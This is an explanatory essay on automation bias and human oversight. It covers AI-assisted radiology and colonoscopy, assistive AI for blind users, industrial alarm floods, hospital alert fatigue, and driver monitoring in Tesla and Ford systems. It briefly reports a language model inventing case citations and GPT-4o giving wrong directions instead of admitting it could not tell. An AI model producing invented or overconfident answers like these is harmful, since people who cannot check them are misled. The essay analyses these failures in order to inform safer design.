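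Experience protects some doctors more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without AI. They did better than the experienced radiologists did with mammograms, but the result rests on only 30 readings per group.

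The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and looks less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of specialists who had no chatbot. This suggests they weren't copying, but doesn't show how they would have responded to a serious error.

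### What the system does not point out

Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because there is no suggestion to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

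A system can cause such errors and still be worth using. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, and a reader's detection rate on the ten unmarked ones falls from 71% to 39%. The reader misses about three more of those ten, but still finds more cancers overall if the marks help them find at least four more of the other 90 than they would have found without the AI.

A Swedish trial with 105,934 women suggests that AI support can improve breast screening overall. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, but they might have been if readers were overlooking what the AI failed to mark. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. Still, it is much stronger evidence about the overall effect than an experiment full of planted mistakes,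 though its results are no reassurance to women whose cancers the AI misses.

Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is useful partly because a radiologist can easily check it by looking at the spot. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why AI helped in screening and did little for doctors working through written cases.

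### Doctors who discount good advice

Designers can't solve the problem just by making their systems less persuasive, because while some people defer too much to AI, some doctors give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their diagnoses on average, although seeing the patient's clinical history did.

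The radiologists didn't ignore the AI. Their answers moved towards its estimates, but not far enough. A simplified version of the model that Agarwal and colleagues use shows what this means. Let $q$ be the probability of disease that a radiologist should assign from her own evidence, and let $L$ be the factor by which the AI's finding should multiply the odds, given that evidence. Her final probability $p$ follows from

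$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times L^{\,b}.$$

The exponent $b$ is the weight she gives the AI. It is 1 if she uses the finding correctly. Agarwal and colleagues call too low a weight *automation neglect* and too high a weight *automation bias*.

Suppose her own evidence makes pneumonia 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's finding should multiply the odds by 16. The correct probability is then 80%. With $b = 0.5$, she multiplies the odds by only 4 and gets 50%. With $b = 1.5$, she multiplies them by 64 and gets 94%.

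Automation neglect makes radiologists benefit less from good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that it can't by itself make them worse off with AI than without it. The AI's estimates did make diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain, so something else must explain the harm. They found that radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

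For example, suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and judges disease to be 80% likely. The AI then flags the same shadow. If the flag is based on nothing else, it adds no new information, so $L$ is 1 and she should stay at 80%. But she may treat it as a second opinion that should multiply the odds by 4. Even if she gives it only half the weight she thinks it deserves, she doubles the odds and arrives at 89%. So a person can discount an AI's advice in general and still give it too much weight in a particular case.

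These errors affect where AI should be used. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's information with their own, many more cases would benefit from using both. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the diseases have no definitive test.

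No single assumption about reliance would fit both these radiologists and the ones who rated mammograms. A hospital that expects too much deference might put a warning beside every suggestion. This could help inexperienced readers resist a wrong suggestion, but it would make readers who already undervalue the AI discount it further. A hospital that expects neglect might present the advice more forcefully and make other readers defer too much. Differences between the two experiments probably affected reliance too. The mammogram readers received a finished answer from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while the chest radiologists received probabilities to combine with their own.

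People also rely less on a system when they see it fail more often, although perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

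If the tool had kept failing at the same rates, that chance would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while its value fell by 20 cents, and people undervalued the most reliable tool by the largest amount. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves.

Reliance also differs from trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behavior that can depend on how much time people have as well as on what they believe. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but a design that counts on them to do so assumes that they will also find the time.

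### Checkers who lose practice

Even a doctor who checks carefully today may lose the ability to do so in a few years. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who rarely do a task by hand would have to take over when the machine failed. The best-known evidence that medical AI could cause this loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

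The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex.

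Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

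A change of habits would still matter to a patient examined on a day without AI, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Another experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the image when AI is marking it, so they may come to wait for the marks instead of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this kind of change "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish results, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They mean that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.

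Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and couldn't settle the question. They also suggested that trials could overstate the benefit of AI if regular use makes doctors worse at working without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use AI, and their unaided rate drops to 22% once they use it regularly. A trial that then finds 28% with AI and 22% without it will show a gain of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before.

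A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% after, which was not clearly different from their starting rate after adjustment.

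The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations the study measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline, because it had few doctors and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

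Trainees may even learn from the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it got better results later, but they studied only six doctors. A longer study, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady in the three years after AI was introduced. People normally improve over that time, though, so the steady results might have hidden a loss of skill.

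Losing a skill isn't always bad. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which people can safely lose because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and can replace broader abilities such as critical reasoning. Someone who loses those abilities may also become worse at judging when to trust the model. We can't tell from the colonoscopy studies whether this happens, because spotting polyps is also a narrow skill.

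### People who cannot check at all

All of these doctors could look at the image themselves, but a blind person who asks an AI what is in front of them often can't check the answer. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most AI agents are designed on the assumption that the user is sighted and can easily check the output and recover from mistakes. When an agent describes a crossing as clear, a blind user has no immediate way to confirm this. A misread medicine label can be just as dangerous, and the user may never discover the error.

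An assistant should be surer of its advice when the user cannot or will not check it. Suppose that stepping in front of a car is 10,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily at a crossing. If the user will act on whatever the assistant tells them, it should call the crossing clear only when the chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 10,000. That threshold rises to about 1 in 100 for a user who will glance at the road and catch 99% of the assistant's mistakes. An assistant tuned for users who check could therefore accept a chance of error 100 times too high for users who don't.

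Existing systems seem poorly prepared for this. Hu and colleagues cite a study of blind people using ChatGPT's live video chat, which was less reliable when something was moving and made mistakes about where things were. In another study, researchers asked GPT-4o for directions over short distances. When the images didn't contain the answer, the model often gave wrong directions instead of saying it couldn't tell.

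Adding a warning to every answer wouldn't be a good solution. Blind users often listen to an assistant while paying attention to their surroundings, and a long description full of caveats can distract them when they most need to concentrate. Hu and colleagues want assistants to ask for more evidence or decline to answer when they are uncertain. This requires an assistant to detect when it is likely to be wrong, but the direction-finding tests suggest that GPT-4o often didn't.

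Hu and colleagues support their case with 778 assistance tasks drawn from 417 publications. About a third involve moving around safely and another third involve reading text. The collection reflects what researchers have worked on, so it can't be used to estimate how often assistants mislead blind people or how many of them notice. Blind users can check some of what an assistant tells them. Someone at a crossing can listen for traffic, although a quiet electric car is hard to hear, and listening is no help with the label on a medicine bottle.

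## Alarms designed for an operator with attention to spare

A person who is able to check a warning also needs time to do it. Engineers often assume the operator will have that time, because they design alarm systems one alarm at a time. For each measurement, such as the level in a tank, they choose a limit and decide what the operator should do when the measurement crosses it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Designing each alarm separately works well if the operator is free when it sounds.

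One fault can set off many alarms. If a pump stops, the tank feeding it may overfill, the flow downstream drops, and a reactor cooled by that flow heats up. Every alarm is correct, but the operator still has to work out that they share a cause. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents for running chemical plants, notes that the right response to any of its 22 alarms depends on the underlying condition, and that acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant. Pilots can face the same problem, as the 737 MAX crews did when they had to deal with several alerts at once.

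### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but couldn't drain out, so it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and couldn't handle so much liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded roughly five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

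In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms between them and spent only 30 seconds on each, they would have needed more than an hour. None of their screens gave an overview of the process, which might have shown them that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms wouldn't have opened the valve, but the operators had hours to find it and respond.

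### Limits on alarm rates

Five years later, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems based on how much information an operator can handle. According to a summary by ABB, a maker of control systems, an operator should receive fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, was published in 2024.

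IChemE describes an *alarm flood* as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 in ten minutes.

Typical targets published by Emerson, another maker of control systems, allow one or two alarms per ten minutes on average and floods less than 1% of the time. Only about 5% of alarms should have high priority, since the label is useless if every alarm has it. These targets are sensible, but 1% of a year is almost 88 hours, and floods tend to come when something has gone badly wrong, so a plant could meet its targets for the year and still overwhelm its operators during an emergency.

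One way plants reduce the number of alarms is with a *dead band*, the margin by which a measurement must fall below its limit before the alarm clears. With a limit of 80 °C and a dead band of 2 °C, the alarm starts at 80 °C and clears only below 78 °C, so a temperature that wobbles between 79 and 81 °C causes one alarm instead of dozens.

Engineers can also add a short delay, so that a momentary spike doesn't set off an alarm, or let operators *shelve* an alarm, which silences it for a while. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* also lists suppressing alarms from equipment that is out of service and dropping a "high" alarm once the "very high" one has sounded. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics experiment where critical alarms notify the on-call expert at any hour, while the rest wait for business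 hours.

These measures may not be enough. Snelgar estimated in an engineering thesis that fixing the worst alarms at a site with no previous alarm management could cut its alarm rate by 40%. But according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the recommendations may require a tenfold cut, and organisations struggle to achieve this without leaving operators less aware of what the plant is doing. A plant with ten times the recommended alarm rate would still have six times the recommended rate after a 40% cut.

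### Why ignoring an alarm can be reasonable

A flood can consist entirely of correct alarms. False alarms cause a different problem, and a detector that seems accurate can produce a lot of them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and wrongly sounds on 5% of safe checks, and that one check in 1,000 involves a real hazard. In 100,000 checks there are 100 hazards, of which it catches 95. It also sounds on 5% of the 99,900 safe checks, which is 4,995 false alarms. By Bayes' rule,

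$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 1 in 54. An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will be right about 98% of the time.

Whether the operator should ignore the alarms depends on how long each one takes to investigate and what harm that could prevent. At five minutes per alarm, finding one real hazard takes about four and a half hours. That is a waste of time if the hazard would cause an hour's repair work, but not if it could kill someone. Even then, the operator has to find the time. If the detector makes 1,000 checks a day, investigating its alarms will take more than four hours a day, so a designer who expects a response to each one is assuming that somebody has those hours free.

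People can easily mistake this for carelessness, because after an accident everyone can see the real alarm that the operator ignored, and nobody counts the 53 or so false ones that came with it. More training or a louder alarm, which a manager might order in response, would not change the chance that an alarm is real. Even a detector that caught every hazard would only raise that chance to 1 in 51. To make half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

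### False alarms compared with misses

False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) showed this with 32 students, who kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no help, some had a perfect alarm, and the others had an alarm that was wrong on 40% of the 80 trials. The alarm's errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

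When the alarm correctly sounded, students used to misses responded in 0.37 seconds and those used to false alarms in 1.69 seconds. Students without an alarm responded to the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The students used to false alarms were evidently, and sensibly, checking the gauge before answering, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. The students used to misses were fooled by only 5% of the misses. Overall, students with the false-alarm-prone system were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm.

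False alarms also made people trust the alarm less when it was silent, even though that alarm never missed a failure. The students' tracking suffered before any alarm sounded, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may conclude that the whole system is bad.

This doesn't mean that designers should generally prefer misses. A missed failure in this experiment hurt nobody, and failures occurred on half of the trials, so even in the false-alarm-prone system, 56% of alarms were correct. Real alarms for rare hazards can be far less reliable. But the experiment shows that a false alarm does harm beyond the time spent checking it.

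### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem with the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. People often blame *alert fatigue*, in which staff become less responsive because they see so many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss warnings that could prevent harm.

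An override rate alone can't show whether this is happening. One medical centre gave its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found that 92% were clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. If doctors had overridden 87% of the alerts, they would have accepted about six, which could have included all four or none. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved.

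Doctors override some alerts much more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such drugs before, which works out to 4% for the other patients. They also overrode a smaller share of warnings for patients with the more serious form of the trait (30%) than for those with the milder form (39%).

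These doctors were clearly not dismissing warnings at random. Many may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning could be wrong, since a drug that causes no trouble for a week may do harm over a year. The figures don't include patient outcomes, but the rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign that the doctors were gradually paying less attention to the warnings.

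Doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts are weaker evidence, because choosing a reason from a list is also the quickest way to close the window. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Any of these can be better than prescribing immediately, but only if the doctor follows through.

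Some overrides are justified because the alert goes to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the medicines that a newly admitted patient takes at home. The reminder appeared when a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. A similar alert appeared when an outpatient clinician merely looked at the record. In both cases, the designers seem to have assumed that whoever opens a record is responsible for the next step.

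Making alerts harder to dismiss gets more compliance, though not necessarily more attention. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. Staff disregarded all but 517 of the 52,146 reminders. Unless those 517 prevented something serious, the reminders mostly taught doctors to ignore alerts. The hospital could make every alert mandatory, but then doctors would struggle to override the system whenever they had a good reason to disagree.

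### AI that sorts or explains alarms

An AI system could filter out false alarms before they reach the operator. Suppose it reviews the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example and passes on 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The operator then sees about 340 alarms, of which 90 are real, so the share of real alarms rises from 1 in 54 to more than 1 in 4. But five more hazards go unflagged, and automation bias could make the operator less likely to spot them.

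This calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the AI may confirm the false alarms instead of removing them, much as the radiologist in the earlier example counted the same shadow twice. An AI filter is therefore most useful when it has other evidence, such as a second sensor or a maintenance log.

AI monitors are also subject to the base-rate problem. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that watches industrial machinery for faults. The prototype raised one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. That 5% rate is better than existing systems achieve, according to the paper, but it would mean 50 false alarms in every 1,000 checks of healthy machines. Twenty tests are too few to measure the rate well, and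 the true figure could plausibly be below 1% or above 20%. In another test, 75% of the prototype's alarms were meaningful, but faults were much more common in that data than they would be in a factory.

Operators handle abnormal situations manually, and mishandled ones are a leading contributor to accidents, according to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026). In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested whether AI advice helps. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a basic alarm system, a second had prioritised alarms, a third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI that detected faults early and explained their consequences and the steps to take.

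In the two scenarios without an alarm flood, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with only the on-screen procedures. In the third, a cooling fault caused a flood, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its results were not clearly better. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler change, did reduce errors during the flood.

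With about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. The operators also couldn't repair the cooling fault from the control room, so the AI may have had less to suggest. Still, the AI helped most when people had attention to spare, and operators have very little time to read an explanation during a flood of alarms.

The drone experiment by Das and colleagues suggests how an assistant might avoid this. Tailored alerts raised detection from 78.5% to 85.8% overall and helped most with problems that arose late in a scene. The assistant that announced everything in full ran out of speaking time before reaching any of these late problems, and people caught only 47.3% of them. The tailored assistant announced 83.2% of them, and people caught 89.5%. Shorter alerts were part of the reason, but the tailored assistant also chose differently which problems to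 mention and when, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had at most four problems, so the task was far less demanding than the one operators faced at Milford Haven. The assistant also had reliable information about what its listener knew, because the researchers had written the briefings. In practice, a nurse may have forgotten or missed the briefing, and "battery low" is a poor alert for someone who doesn't know which of 12 pumps it refers to.

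### Interruptions at the wrong moment

Chatbots and coding assistants increasingly offer help without being asked, so they too have to judge whether their user has attention to spare. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) notes that the same interruption can be more or less disruptive depending on the person's mental load and which part of a task they are doing.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional programmers who spent five days using an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. Programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed a change, meaning that they had saved a finished piece of work. The assistant also made suggestions just after a programmer had rejected one of its edits, in case they wanted an alternative or an explanation. Programmers dismissed 62% of those.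 Many had presumably rejected the edit because they wanted to get on with their work.

Programmers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for answers they had asked for. The difference may be partly because they ask for help with harder things. The study was also small, with 229 suggestions, and programmers engaging with a suggestion doesn't mean it was good.

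Whether a suggestion is worth making can depend on its timing. Suppose one in four of a coding assistant's suggestions is useful and saves ten minutes, so the average suggestion saves two and a half. If an interruption takes up one minute of the programmer's time after a commit and five in the middle of a difficult function, the assistant should make suggestions after the commit and hold them during the function. Even if half of its suggestions were useful, interrupting the difficult function would save no time on average.

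## Drivers assumed to be watching and ready to take over

Someone supervising a partly automated car often has to notice that something is wrong without an alarm. In *partial automation*, which the car industry calls Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. This only works if the driver keeps paying attention even though the car rarely needs help, and can resume driving within seconds.

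### Why reliable systems leave people unprepared

The loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about is one reason people are poorly prepared to take over. The feel for how strongly to act and when fades most. When the operator of an automated plant has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they also have to take unusual actions. They need to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency has given them more to do.

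The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

When a car's driving system works well for weeks, the driver checks it less and their attention drifts. They lose track of the cars around them and what those cars are about to do, which researchers call a loss of *situation awareness*. When the system encounters a situation it can't handle, the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and act. At 70 mph, a driver who needs four seconds to do this will travel about 125 metres before touching the brake.

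Experiments support parts of this account. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite a study in which people braked later in an emergency if the automation had always worked than if it had worked only half the time. They also describe the "lumberjack hypothesis", which holds that, just as taller trees fall harder, automation that performs better in routine use has worse consequences when it fails. But they cite other studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness, because drivers with a reason to stay alert could use the attention they saved on steering. Drivers therefore don't always lose track of the road, but a carmaker can't count on every driver being motivated to stay alert.

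Lost skill may matter less than lost awareness, at least for simple control tasks. In a 1950s experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead. After a break of one or two years they were worse at it, but they regained their skill in about 15 minutes. That is very short for a refresher course but far too long for an emergency on a motorway.

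Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Partial driving automation relies on the driver to handle failures that develop this quickly.

### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, from August 2021 to April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, the crash was unrelated to Autopilot, or the evidence was inconclusive.

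In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver would have had at least five seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres. In 19 of those 59, the driver would have had at least ten seconds.

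Most drivers did little with that time. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered only in the last second or not at all. In one crash in North Carolina, a Tesla travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the child or made the crash less severe.

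These figures show that when Autopilot failed to deal with a hazard, the driver often failed as a backup. They don't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time and braked. They also don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since distracted people crash without Autopilot too.

A crash rate would be more informative, but NHTSA found that Tesla's data had too many gaps to calculate a reliable one. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. For many of the later crashes, investigators also had to rely mainly on Tesla's own descriptions. Outsiders may know even less. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted the reasons two of its cars had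 been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on.

### What steering torque measures

The drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's test of attention, which at the time relied heavily on *steering torque*, the turning force that a driver's hands apply to the wheel. A torque sensor can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking, so it can miss a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel.

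Autopilot's model of the driver was misspecified because it treated hands on the wheel as evidence that the driver was watching the road. Tesla could have required more force or more frequent contact, but no setting for either would have shown where the driver was looking. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the board had repeatedly urged six carmakers that relied on steering-wheel torque alone to find a better way to check drivers' attention.

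Autopilot also treated torque on the wheel above a certain level as the driver's decision to take over the steering. It then switched off lane-keeping but left cruise control on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering it. NHTSA attributed 111 of the 956 crashes to drivers who appeared to have done this by accident or without realising it. It studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

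Drivers using Autopilot had to apply some force to the steering wheel to show that they were paying attention, but the system treated too much force as an attempt to take over steering. A driver who only wanted to shift the car slightly within its lane could accidentally switch off the automated steering. An attentive driver would presumably have noticed the car drifting and corrected it. NHTSA blames the crashes on inattention combined with Autopilot's design.

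This mistake was less dangerous in other carmakers' systems. In the ones NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself, so the system didn't have to determine whether the driver wanted to take over for good. Autopilot also resisted the driver's attempts to steer, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

### The recall and later investigations

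Tesla says its systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA put more of the blame on the design. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use very freely, and thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. Carmakers can predict that some drivers will misuse the system, for example by reading a phone at 70 mph, so a safe design has to account for it.

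The recall was a software update. The trade site Teslarati reports that it added checks on the driver and suspended people from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024, it opened another, RQ24009, into whether the recall update was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that happened after the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers most likely to reverse it are probably those who get so many warnings that they find them annoying.

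Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, can obey traffic signals and change lanes, but it also needs a driver to supervise it. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) reported crashes in which ordinary road conditions impaired the cameras' view and the system warned the driver too late to react or not at all. In each crash, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

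In September 2026 a member of Congress wrote to the US transport secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos don't establish how common this is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, the cars' checks failed to detect drivers who were asleep and unable to take over.

### Cameras that track the driver's eyes

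Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers with a camera pointed at their faces, which seems an obvious improvement on measuring steering torque. The camera lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they watch the road. In early 2024, cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia with no braking by the drivers or the cars, killing three people.

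In San Antonio the driver was apparently following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road for a total of one second. BlueCruise classified him as attentive because it counted drivers as distracted only if they looked away continuously for more than five seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey, spending 96% of it not watching the road, without ever getting an alert.

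The camera also couldn't tell whether something was blocking the driver's view. In Philadelphia it recorded the driver facing forward with her eyes open, but she was holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had someone look at a phone in that position, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Ford had designed the system to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness.

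Both drivers were relying on a car poorly equipped for the hazard ahead. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a bridge or sign for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect that system to work in such conditions either. Ford had a good reason to avoid false alarms, but this design leaves the driver as the only protection against a stopped car at high speed. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

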